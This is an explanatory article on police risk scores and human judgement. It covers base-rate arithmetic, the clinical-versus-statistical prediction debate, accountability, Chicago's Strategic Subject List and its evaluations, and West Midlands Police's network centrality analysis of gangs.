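# Risk Scores and Human Judgement in Policing: Who Decides, and Who Answers for the Decision

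## Scores, judgement and responsibility: the ideas needed

A risk score is a number or grade, computed from recorded data, that ranks people by how likely they are to offend or to be harmed. Police officers use such scores to decide whom to visit, watch or protect. Judges in many American courts see one before they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Detectives also use match scores, which measure the similarity between two items, such as two face images. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than 200 risk assessment tools may be available to criminal justice agencies worldwide.

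When police use a risk score, a person usually makes the final decision. This works only if the score is roughly as exact as it looks and the person still judges the case. When it goes wrong, somebody has to answer for the result, and it is often hard to say who.

### How a score is made

Developers start with old cases whose outcomes they know, such as records of several thousand people whom a court released before trial, showing who was arrested again. They look for facts in the records that tend to go with rearrest, such as a young age or missed court dates, and estimate how much weight each fact deserves. A common method is logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of the outcome when the other facts stay the same. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that American courts use before trial, has nine weighted factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026)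 report in *Man and Machine* that its designers seem to have rounded the multipliers from a regression to whole numbers to make scoring easier, so a multiplier of 1.8 would become two points.

The total is then converted further. COMPAS, a commercial American tool, turns a raw score into a decile, which is a person's place in a ranking divided into ten equal parts. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A decile of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of the predicted outcome. The PSA gives separate scores for a new crime, a new violent crime and a missed court date, and a further set of rules converts them into recommended release conditions. Judges may disregard the recommendation, as the Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* explains. A decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override.

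All this can create false precision, the appearance of exactness that the data or method cannot support. Kent and colleagues imagine one person with a score of 29, just inside "low risk", and another with 30, just inside "medium". Their risks are almost the same, but their treatment may differ a good deal. No calculation can settle where the line belongs, because moving it reduces one kind of mistake and increases another. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from 2018 to 2021. The tool's designers deliberately accepted more "cautious errors", which overstate a person's risk, to have fewer "dangerous errors", which understate it.

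Another problem is that developers want to predict offending but can count only recorded arrests, charges and convictions. Much crime never enters these records, and police find more crime where they look more. A tool that predicts rearrest very well may therefore be predicting police activity as well as behaviour, and choosing its weights more carefully will not remove the problem.

### Why most flags can be wrong

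A hypothetical police force scores 10,000 people on their risk of committing serious violence over the next year. Of these, 100 will commit it, so the base rate (the share of scored people for whom the predicted event happens) is 1%. The force flags everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

| | Commit serious violence | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,180 | 9,200 |
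| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 80 of the 100 violent people, so its recall, the share of violent people it flags, is 80%. It flags 800 people in total, of whom 720 are not violent, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are violent, is 10%.

Nothing is broken here. The tool wrongly flags only about 7% of the harmless people, but there are 99 times as many harmless people as violent ones, and 7% of a very large group swamps 80% of a very small one. In symbols, with *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the share of harmless people flagged:

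precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If *r* and *f* stay the same and the base rate rises to 20%, precision rises to about 73%. The same tool would therefore be wrong about most of the people it flagged for murder but right about most of those it flagged for shoplifting, if shoplifting were common enough among the people scored.

The flag is still informative, because a flagged person in the example is ten times as likely to be violent as the average person on the list. That may be ample reason to offer help but a very poor reason to lock someone up. Kent and colleagues similarly argue that many false alarms may be tolerable when they lead to extra protection for possible victims of domestic abuse, but intolerable when they lead to detention.

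Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that prove correct, is misleading when few people offend. The invented tool is right about 9,260 people out of 10,000, or 92.6%, but a useless rule that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of them. Researchers therefore often report the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who offends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented tool would reach about 0.86 or better, whereas six real American pretrial tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 in a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. The AUC takes no account of the base rate, so a tool with a respectable AUC can still produce a list made up mostly of false alarms. A review article from Palo Alto University puts the precision of tools that predict violent offending at 41%,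 which means that fewer than half of the people in the high-risk group went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of low-risk classifications proved correct.

### The case for the formula

Psychologists were arguing about formulas of this kind long before police forces adopted them. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* as a question of how to combine facts once somebody has gathered them. A clinician can interview a patient, rate the patient's hostility from one to five, and then either enter the rating into an equation or weigh it alongside everything else known about the case. The second method is holistic judgement, and most professionals assumed it was better.

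Meehl had about 20 studies comparing formulas with human judgement in 1954, and by 1996 there were 136. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the human. A later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were nearly tied in about half the studies, so the formula's advantage is more modest than the debate's reputation suggests. A tie still tends to favour the formula, because it costs less and always gives the same answer for the same information.

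Those studies cover health and behaviour in general. For crime, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that directly compared the two methods, with 45,673 risk judgements in total. The tools' total scores predicted offending significantly better than unstructured judgement.

Inconsistency seems to be a large part of the reason. In one American jurisdiction described by the Brookings Institution, some judges released roughly half of their defendants before trial and others almost 90%. That spread alone is weak evidence of inconsistency, since a strict judge may care more about preventing crime and less about jailing harmless people. But such a judge should jail the riskiest defendants first. In a 2018 study of bail decisions, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that the stricter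 judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk. Judges also released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those at 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people facing minor charges.

Even a model trained only to imitate the judges would have prevented more crime than they did. It applied their own habits more consistently, without any information they lacked.

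Comparisons like this are difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg's team got round much of this problem because cases were randomly assigned to judges, so they could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. Their simulation suggested that a machine-learning model they had built could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The tools that courts use may not match it. When Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment with the decisions of judges working unaided, the recommendations had the higher error rate and were needlessly harsh on cash bail.

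### The case for judgement

Meehl also described the best-known exception. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation, because the broken leg is decisive and the equation has no term for it. Broken legs are too rare to have shown up in the data.

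Police officers often know important facts that no form records. Kent and colleagues give the example of a person whom a gang is actively targeting, which a list of past convictions would not show. But officers also notice a person's manner, clothes and tone of voice, which may predict nothing. Facts that justify overriding a score are rare and obvious, yet people commonly believe they have spotted an exception. Kent and colleagues cite one study of overrides which found that clinicians who adjusted a tool's scores made its predictions less accurate overall, though upward adjustments did less damage than downward ones. People who adjust a score are often reacting to something it already includes, such as a long criminal record, and so count it twice.

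Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm, in research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe. These judges were more likely to detain defendants whose files showed aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how a defendant will behave. With only 62 judges in the sample, this is no more than suggestive evidence that extra information helps people who know which parts of it matter.

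In *Trial by Mathematics*, the lawyer Laurence Tribe (1971) raised a different worry, about how a number affects people who have to weigh it against everything else. He discussed the California case of *People v. Collins*, in which a prosecutor multiplied together some invented probabilities (one man in four has a moustache, one car in ten is partly yellow) and told the jury that a random couple had one chance in 12 million of fitting the witnesses' description. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction. Among other faults, the prosecutor had confused the chance that a random couple fits the description with the chance that a couple who fit it are innocent. If the culprits could be any of 24 million couples, about two couples will fit, and on that evidence alone the accused pair are as likely to be innocent as guilty. The same base rate problem arises whenever a match score singles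 out one person from millions.

Tribe's main target was a more careful proposal by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who wanted jurors to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In their example, the police find a palm print on the knife used in a murder, and the print matches the defendant and one person in a thousand. They calculated that a juror who was 25% sure of the defendant's guilt before learning of the print should be 99.7% sure afterwards. Tribe pointed out that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife, and that somebody might have planted the evidence to frame the defendant. If each has a 10% chance, the answer drops to 75%. Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had left out these possibilities because they were awkward to fit into the formula.

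Tribe called this the dwarfing of soft variables, meaning that people give too much weight to what they can count and overlook the rest. Putting numbers on only some of the evidence may therefore produce more mistakes than using no numbers at all. He added that the 99.7% concerned only who held the knife, and that a jury shown such an imposing figure may forget to consider whether that person meant to kill.

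Part of Tribe's argument would hold even if the probabilities were accurate. A juror who must estimate the probability of guilt early in a trial can hardly keep presuming innocence. A court that convicts at a stated 95% probability of guilt is openly accepting a one-in-twenty chance of punishing an innocent person. Tribe thought that a legal system does harm by saying this, even if everyone knows that errors happen.

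Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, replied that keeping numbers out of court leaves fact-finding to intuition and its known biases. Research on prediction since Meehl mostly supports them. The question is harder to settle for trials, because researchers can check a forecast against what happened later but usually have no comparable way to check a verdict.

It is unclear how far Tribe's objection applies to policing. He limited it to the formal use of mathematics at trial, and conceded that a professional body with the skill and time to master the methods might avoid being distracted by them. Police officers handle scores far more often than jurors do, but their training and available time vary a great deal from force to force.

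### The compromise, and how it can fail

Structured professional judgement is meant to combine the discipline of a formula with the flexibility of human judgement. The assessor must consider a fixed list of factors that research has linked to the outcome, but reaches a conclusion without adding up points. All 43 police forces in England and Wales use a tool of this type, the Active Risk Management System (ARMS), for registered sex offenders in the community. A specialist officer rates six risk factors, such as hostility, and five protective factors, such as steady work, then combines these ratings with a statistical score from another tool, the Risk Matrix 2000. The result is a high, medium or low priority, which guides how often officers visit the offender.

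On average, structured judgement is nearly as accurate as purely statistical tools, and Palo Alto University's review found no significant difference between them. Its weakness is inconsistency, since two officers can follow the procedure faithfully and give the same man different ratings. A national evaluation published in 2020 found that heavy caseloads and uneven training had kept ARMS from delivering all its intended benefits.

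The person in charge may override any of these tools too freely or hardly at all. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. An officer who follows a good score in an ordinary case is trusting it reasonably, but following it despite a decisive fact that the score doesn't account for is automation bias. Evidence on how common this is varies by setting, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of it among American judges.

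### Three kinds of opacity

A person needs some idea of where a score came from to disagree with it sensibly. One obstacle is trade secrecy. The company behind COMPAS has never published its source code. When Eric Loomis challenged his sentence partly on that ground, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016 that it was enough to see what went into the tool and what came out. Police forces also have a reason for secrecy, because people who know what triggers a high score may hide those things.

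Technical complexity is a separate obstacle from secrecy, and disclosure does not remove it. HART used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Someone could read the code and still be unable to say how much a given conviction had counted. The two obstacles are easy to confuse. Kent and colleagues describe COMPAS as a machine-learning tool whose workings would stay obscure even after publication, while the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum. If these reconstructions are right, COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, and a court could fix that by ordering disclosure.

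Lost documentation gets less attention than secrecy or complexity. Even a simple, public formula can't explain a past decision if nobody kept the version in force on the day, the data that went into it, or the officer's reasons for acting. An agency can later disclose a secret formula, and experts can study a complicated one for years, but nobody can recover records that weren't kept. Kent and colleagues want agencies to be able to show which variables produced any past decision.

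### Cause, blame and accountability

Suppose a man spends a weekend in a cell because an officer relied on a high score, and the score was high because a clerk attached another man's convictions to his file. The clerk, the officer and the chief constable who bought the tool all helped to cause the detention, because causing a harm means only contributing to it.

A person is to blame only if they could have known better and acted better, but didn't. An officer with ten minutes to decide and no access to the underlying file may not be to blame. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened and put it right, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The chief constable owes the man an explanation even if the tool is good and was bought with care.

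The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson did not think this excused anybody, and argued for judging each official by what that person did and could have known. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams of programmers build on other teams' code, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame "the computer", and the companies that own the product disclaim liability. A police risk score also involves the people who chose the cut-off, the officers who entered the records and the committee that approved the tool. If nobody in this chain answers for a wrongful detention, the result is diffused responsibility.

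Blame can also be concentrated on the wrong people. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the criticism fell on the control-room operators. A light on their panel had gone out when the controls signalled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open and the operators had no direct reading of its position.

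An officer or judge who signs off a score can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Agencies often call this person the human in the loop, meaning that nobody acts on a score until a person has approved it. The person's name is then on the decision, whether or not they had the time and information to refuse. Agreeing with the score can also be safer for their career, because an official who overrides a recommendation and proves wrong has nobody else to blame. Researchers have examined this possibility in Kentucky's bail courts.

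## Chicago's Strategic Subject List: a score built from arrests and associates

From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police had a risk score for gun violence but never settled what an officer should do about a high one. Engineers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led by Miles Wernick, used federal money to calculate the scores from police records. The official name was the Strategic Subject List, but newspapers usually called it the "heat list".

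The idea for the list came from the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that Chicago's murders clustered in a small number of social networks. A man whose friends get shot is in more danger than you would predict from his own record. If police could find such men early, they could warn them or offer to help them get out of danger.

### How the pilot chose 426 people

The pilot version used only two facts about each person, both drawn from joint arrests. Suppose police arrested Adam with Ben, who was later murdered. Adam has a first-degree link to a murder victim. If police arrested Adam only with Carl, and arrested Carl another time with Ben, Adam has a second-degree link. The model counted both kinds of link over the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated Adam's risk of being murdered. A close friend of Ben's who had never been arrested with anyone else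 would have no link to the murder.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the RAND Corporation's evaluation of the pilot, describes a problem with the highest scores. The model assumed that risk rises faster with every extra link, so it gave people with many links odds of murder thousands of times those of the general public. These figures probably reflected the shape of the curve more than anyone's actual danger, and they were capped at "500+". The 500 that later looked like a maximum score seems to have started as a fix for results that nobody believed.

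Police headquarters then edited the list. Each of the 22 districts was supposed to get the names of its 20 highest scorers and anyone else who scored 500 or more, but staff changed some of the names based on their own intelligence. As a result, the 426 people on the final list, which went to district commanders in March 2013, had high scores but were not simply the 426 highest scorers.

### A score for almost everyone with a recent arrest

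Later versions dropped the short list and scored large numbers of people. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* dataset, which covers arrests up to July 2016, contains scores from 0 to 500 based on eight inputs. These are the person's age at the latest arrest, the number of times they had been shot, the number of times they had been a victim of serious assault, their arrests for violence, for drugs and for weapons offences, their gang affiliation, and whether their criminal activity was rising or falling.

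Everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, whatever the arrest was for. Shooting victims who had never been arrested did not get one, because victims had no identifying number in police records. Version 5 scored 398,684 people, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

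Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age accounted for roughly 89% of the variation in scores. Working backwards from the published data, The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated that, for people with otherwise identical records, each extra decade of age lowered the score by about 40 points. Nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. Having been shot or assaulted raised a score much more than a weapons arrest did, and gang affiliation barely affected it.

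A police spokesman had said that a score of 250 brought someone to the department's attention. Posadas counted 287,404 people above that level, or 72% of everyone scored. Some of them were no doubt in serious danger, but a cut-off that includes nearly three-quarters of the list doesn't help anyone choose between the people on it.

The list's size also makes one of the department's favourite statistics less impressive. After a violent weekend in May 2016, Superintendent Eddie Johnson said that about 78% of the people murdered had been on the list (quoted in Miller, 2016, *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"*). But in the year RAND studied, 79% of Chicago's murder victims had a criminal history of some kind, so a list of people with arrest records might have done about as well. Johnson also said that about 1,300 people were driving much of the violence, but the Times found that the 1,400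 highest scorers accounted for less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016.

High scores were informative. More than a third of the people with the highest possible score, 500, were involved in a shooting or murder during 2016, as victim or offender. Some of this was hindsight, because the scores included events up to July of that year, but the Times thought the effect was small. It estimated that a man with a score of 460 who was shot in April would score about 20 points higher by July. Most people with a score of 500 were not involved in a shooting that year, and an officer couldn't tell from the score whether a person was more likely to fire a gun or be shot.

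### The teenager with a score of 500

One score of 500 in the published data made no sense. It belonged to a black teenager from North Lawndale who had four drug arrests in four years and had recently been beaten up. He had never been shot, and police had never arrested him for violence or for having a gun. About 240 other people had similar profiles, yet he was one of only 153 people in the city with that score.

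South Side Weekly asked Wernick why. He looked the teenager up in the full version and explained that the model first scored each person on their own record, then adjusted the result for the people arrested alongside them. An unusually large number of the people arrested with this teenager had been involved in shootings.

Wernick's reasoning for the adjustment is reasonable. If two men are often arrested together, and one has been shot twice and the other once, the difference is probably luck, and the second man should not be treated as much safer. But the city left the adjustment out of the data it released, so no one could work out from the public file why this teenager had a perfect score.

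Official accounts of this step conflict. The police said in 2016 that the new model was based on a person's own recent involvement in crime, and the Inspector General later wrote that co-arrests were no longer among the variables by version 5. Wernick's account is more convincing for this case because he had the full record. The Times also reproduced most scores closely without data on associates, so the adjustment probably made little difference to most people's scores and a very large difference to a few.

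### What RAND found

RAND studied whether being on the 2013 list changed what happened to people over the following year. The cleanest test would have been to put high-risk people on the list at random, but the police refused. Saunders and colleagues instead built a comparison group from 17,754 people who weren't on the list but had at least one link to a murder victim.

The researchers estimated, for each person, the probability *p* that somebody with that record would end up on the list, and gave each unlisted person a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). An unlisted person with an estimated 80% chance of being listed counted as four people, and one with a 10% chance counted as about a ninth of a person. The weighted group closely resembled the listed one in age, race and arrests, and provided about as much statistical information as 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower, 209 against 269,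 so the researchers also adjusted for risk score.

| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Any weapon-related outcome | 1.18 | No |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people got shot, but a large effect in either direction is still possible. The margin of error that Saunders and colleagues report for shootings runs from a cut of about 60% to a rise of about 75%. Three of the 426 people on the list became murder victims, out of 405 victims in the whole city, so the list's precision and recall in predicting murder were each about 0.7%.

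The city's murder rate did fall by about four a month when the list came in, but murders were already declining. The researchers found a similar fall when they tested the data as if the list had started in October 2012, or in any month between then and the real start.

Saunders and colleagues also use an invented example to show why a much better model might not help. In it, a new method finds six future killers among 100,000 people where the old one found one, a 500% improvement. They estimate that the new method would still miss nearly 99.5% of the killers in a typical city, and police would have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach the six.

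The one clear difference was in arrests for shootings, and it rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. With five outcomes tested, there was roughly a 5% chance that one of them would look this strong by luck. Headquarters had also edited the list using intelligence that the researchers couldn't see. If staff added people they already suspected of violence, those people would have been more likely to be arrested even without the list.

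If the difference is real, it may be because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which is the explanation police gave RAND. John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, said that the programme "just got lost" among other initiatives until police needed to find suspects, according to Fortune (2016). The researchers saw no sign that being on the list provoked people into shooting. Extra police attention might also have led to the arrests. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have a contact card, the form that officers fill in after a street stop, but this extra contact explained almost none of the difference.

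As Saunders and colleagues allow, this may have improved justice by identifying more of the people who fired the shots. But if detectives start from a list of 426 names, arrests among those 426 will go up whether or not the right people are on it. The study also counted arrests without following them to a verdict.

### The department's reply

The Chicago Police Department replied within days in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It pointed out that RAND had studied version 1, while officers were now using version 5, which was "more than 3 times as accurate". It also noted that RAND had tested what happened when police used the model, not the model itself.

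The last point is correct, and RAND had made it first. The claim about accuracy is harder to assess because the department didn't say what it had measured, but accuracy probably did improve somewhat. In the pilot, 29 of the 426 people (6.8%) were victims of a shooting or arrested for one within a year. Saunders and colleagues cite the developers' figure for a later version of the model, which was 29% of the top 400 people over 18 months.

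RAND's main criticism was that police had no plan for using the predictions, a problem that better predictions didn't solve. Commanders could choose how to respond to the people on their lists. In 43 interviews, they mostly described telling officers to visit listed people, or to make contact if they noticed them. Nobody mentioned the list in 69% of the presentations that RAND observed at the department's performance meetings. One suggestion senior officers did make was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer.

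The department said it had since fixed this with Custom Notifications, home visits in which police and community workers warned people of their risk and offered them services. These visits now took place in every district. Nobody outside the department could check whether they worked, and the Inspector General later found that neither the police nor RAND ever evaluated versions 2 to 5 of the model. Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union told South Side Weekly that the department met every criticism by saying it no longer used the old version. An agency can always use this defence if it updates its model faster than anyone can study it.

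### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General's advisory came out in January 2020, about twelve weeks after the police shut the programme down. Much of it concerns routine administration, which turned out to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Wernick had said that events of the past few months mattered most to a person's score, so for more than two years officers used scores whose most important information was out of date. People whose lives had calmed down kept their high scores, while anyone first arrested in 2017 had no score. A small share of the records were plainly wrong, including some that showed people committing crimes after they had died.

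The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and described the wrong inputs, and two commanders knew of no formal training at all. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or their associates, and an officer who handled intelligence for a district said that everyone with a score was in a gang. The police's own data identified 16.3% as confirmed gang members.

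The commander's figure included associates, so the two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, but no reasonable definition of "associate" would explain so large a gap. The mistake could also do a lot of damage. Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of the city's black men in their twenties had a score, which meant only that police had arrested them at some point in four years. An officer who took a score as a sign of gang membership would have been wrong about many of them.

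The model also counted an arrest against a person even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted them. Such arrests may still help predict the danger a person is in, and the Inspector General took no position on whether they do. The objection was that counting them was unfair. A person who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges after a later arrest, so an offence they had never been found guilty of might add to their punishment.

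The final version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, arrived in January 2019. It removed some of the false precision by replacing the 500-point scale with five tiers and giving a probability for each. According to the Chicago Police Department, people in the top tier had a 27–35% chance of being a victim or an arrestee in a shooting or murder within 18 months, and people in the bottom tier had less than a 1% chance. These figures made it clear that most people in the top tier would not be involved in a shooting. The department dropped the model ten months later, when the federal funding ended.

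### How an offer of help became a list of suspects

Officials repeatedly said the list was meant to help people. A spokesman told Chicago magazine in 2017 that police did not use it for enforcement, or even for deciding whom to question. The department's own paperwork is hard to reconcile with this. District commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria when choosing people for a programme of tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. Every sworn officer could look up a score, whether or not their job involved the programme. The sheriff's office also had access, though senior police staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency did.

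Chicago magazine cites records showing that in 2016 police attempted 1,024 notification visits and completed 558, and that only 26 people came to a meeting where they could get support. The magazine compares these figures with the 280 people with scores whom police arrested in four gang raids. That comparison proves less than it seems to, because almost anyone police arrest in a gang raid will have been arrested in the previous four years and will therefore have a score. The department's press releases are more telling, because they gave the number of arrestees with scores as if a score were evidence of guilt.

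Officers who visited people on the list offered job training or addiction treatment, but also warned that prosecutors would seek the highest possible charges if they were arrested again. Robert McDaniel, whose record consisted of cannabis possession and illegal gambling, got one of the early visits in 2013. Gunmen later shot him twice, and Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, drawing on Matt Stroud's reporting for The Verge, blames the police attention. A single case can't show whether the prediction was accurate or the visit helped make it come true.

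Other researchers in Chicago decided in advance how their predictions would be used. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on police records to predict only who would be shot, partly because arrests reflect police decisions as well as behaviour. They report in a revised version of the paper that almost 17% of the 500 people the model ranked at highest risk were shot within 18 months, about 106 times the city average. About five in six were not shot, an error rate the researchers accept for offers of help but not for police action. The predictions are also a poor measure of who will shoot someone else.

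A closely related model picked some of the men for READI Chicago, which offered an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. The organisers gave the police no information about the men. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial with 2,456 men (*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, 2024). Their main measure of serious violence did not fall significantly, although the results were much better among men whom outreach workers had referred. Keeping the police out therefore doesn't guarantee success, but it does prevent them from using a list of possible victims to look for suspects.

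### Who was answerable

Nobody seems to have decided to make that change in Chicago. Wernick told Chicago magazine that nobody should use the scores to arrest, harass or punish people, though he had put likely victims and likely offenders on a single scale. The commanders had a list of names and an instruction to act, but no guidance on how. A detective with an unsolved shooting could hardly be expected to ignore a list of people likely to be involved in shootings. Each of them has a fair excuse, so responsibility becomes diffused.

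Police headquarters has a weaker excuse. It opened the scores to every officer, allowed commanders to use them in choosing people for tougher prosecution, and let the training go out of date. During the pilot it had already encouraged commanders to use tougher legal sanctions against people on the list. The department's leaders could have reversed any of this with a written order. Meanwhile, their spokesmen were assuring the public that the scores played no part in enforcement. The leaders owed the people on the list an explanation, even if no leader had foreseen the result. The Inspector General addressed the advisory to an interim superintendent, directed its criticisms at the department as a whole, and named no official as responsible.

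## Police network analysis in England: what a central position does and does not show

Network analysis is the study of recorded links between people to find groups and their central members. West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham and Coventry, have used it to look for the people whose departure would do most to break up a criminal group. The links they used were similar to those in Chicago's pilot model, which scored people by their recorded links to murder victims.

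West Midlands Police's *An Analysis of Serious and Organised Crime Networks* (2020) describes a network of 79,494 people and 247 criminal groups, joined by 610,313 links. The area has almost 2.8 million residents, according to West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2020), so the network contains about one person for every 35 residents. Many people in the network may have only a slight connection to organised crime, and some may have none.

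### How records become a network

The force had no reliable list of who belonged to which gang, so its Data Analytics Lab built one from intelligence logs, the short reports in which officers note what they have seen or been told. The lab used Word2vec, a program that finds words that occur in similar contexts, to look for other words that officers used like "gang". The final list of words included "crew", "family", "brothers" and "bar". The lab then searched the logs for gang names combined with these words.

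When a log matched, the lab linked everyone named in it to the gang and to one another. West Midlands Police acknowledge that this picks up hostile associations as well as friendly ones. A shopkeeper named in a log because a gang was threatening him would be linked to that gang. The lab then linked people listed as suspects or offenders on the same crime record if at least one of them already had a gang connection. Nobody on the record needed a conviction. Finally, it linked prisoners who had shared a cell for 30 days or more, again if at least one already had a gang connection.

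A link from a shared crime starts with a strength of 1, and a link from a shared cell starts at 0.001. Links from a log are weaker the more people it names, and all links weaken with age. These settings are partly a matter of opinion. The June minutes of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2021) record that a member asked about the weights in a similar network of drug gangs, and Davin Parrott of the lab replied that they came initially from discussions with intelligence specialists.

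### Three ways to be central

Centrality measures how well connected or well placed a person is in a network. The simplest version, degree, counts a person's direct links. Betweenness counts how often a person lies on the shortest chain of links between two other people. If two chains are equally short, each counts as half. Someone with only two links can have high betweenness if those links are the only connection between two groups.

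Katz centrality counts all the routes that start from a person, including indirect ones, and gives less weight to longer routes:

Katz score = 1 + *αw*₁ + *α*²*w*₂ + *α*³*w*₃ + …

Here *w*₁ is the number of one-step routes from that person, *w*₂ is the number of two-step routes, and so on. The discount *α* has to be small enough for the sum to be finite. If *α* is 0.1, each extra step makes a route count a tenth as much. Because longer routes also count, a link to a well-connected person adds more to the score than a link to somebody with no other associates.

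The three measures can give different results even in a tiny network. In an invented example, police records link Aaron, Bilal and Craig to one another, and Eddie, Femi and Gary to one another. Donna is linked only to Craig and Eddie.

| | Degree | Katz (*α* = 0.1) | Betweenness | Betweenness if police missed a Craig–Femi link | Betweenness if the Donna–Eddie link is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
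| Aaron, Bilal (each) | 2 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Craig | 3 | 1.38 | 8 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Donna | 2 | 1.28 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Eddie | 3 | 1.38 | 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Femi | 2 | 1.26 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Gary | 2 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Craig and Eddie tie for first on degree and Katz centrality, but Donna ranks first on betweenness. Every chain connecting the nine possible pairs of one person from Craig's trio and one from Eddie's runs through her.

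If Craig and Femi talk every week on an app that police have never seen, adding that link lowers Donna's betweenness from 9 to 1.5 and Craig ranks first. If the woman in Eddie's log was someone else with Donna's name, removing that link lowers Donna's betweenness to zero and Craig again ranks first.

Even if every link is correct, Donna's central position in police records is not, on its own, evidence of guilt. She could be Craig's sister, named in a log because she lives at his address, and Eddie could be a former partner whom she reported for threatening her. A woman who carries messages between two gangs would get the same score if she had the same links. People the police watch closely can also rank high, because officers write more logs about them and each log can add links.

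A low centrality score doesn't show that someone is innocent. *The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) analyses an Italian drug case in which one courier drove a truck carrying more than five kilograms of cocaine but had a betweenness score of zero. Only four of the 16 people who stayed central for most of the investigation had high status in the organisation. The rest mostly handled practical matters such as arranging purchases and deliveries.

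### Ranking people for removal

The West Midlands lab calculated degree, betweenness and two measures related to Katz centrality, then used betweenness to work out how to dismantle each group. The algorithm removes the person with the highest betweenness, recalculates everyone else's score and repeats the process. The force's interactive dashboard for intelligence staff listed up to 50 members of a group in recommended order of removal. "Removal" could mean a prison sentence, supervision by an offender manager or a person's own decision to stop offending.

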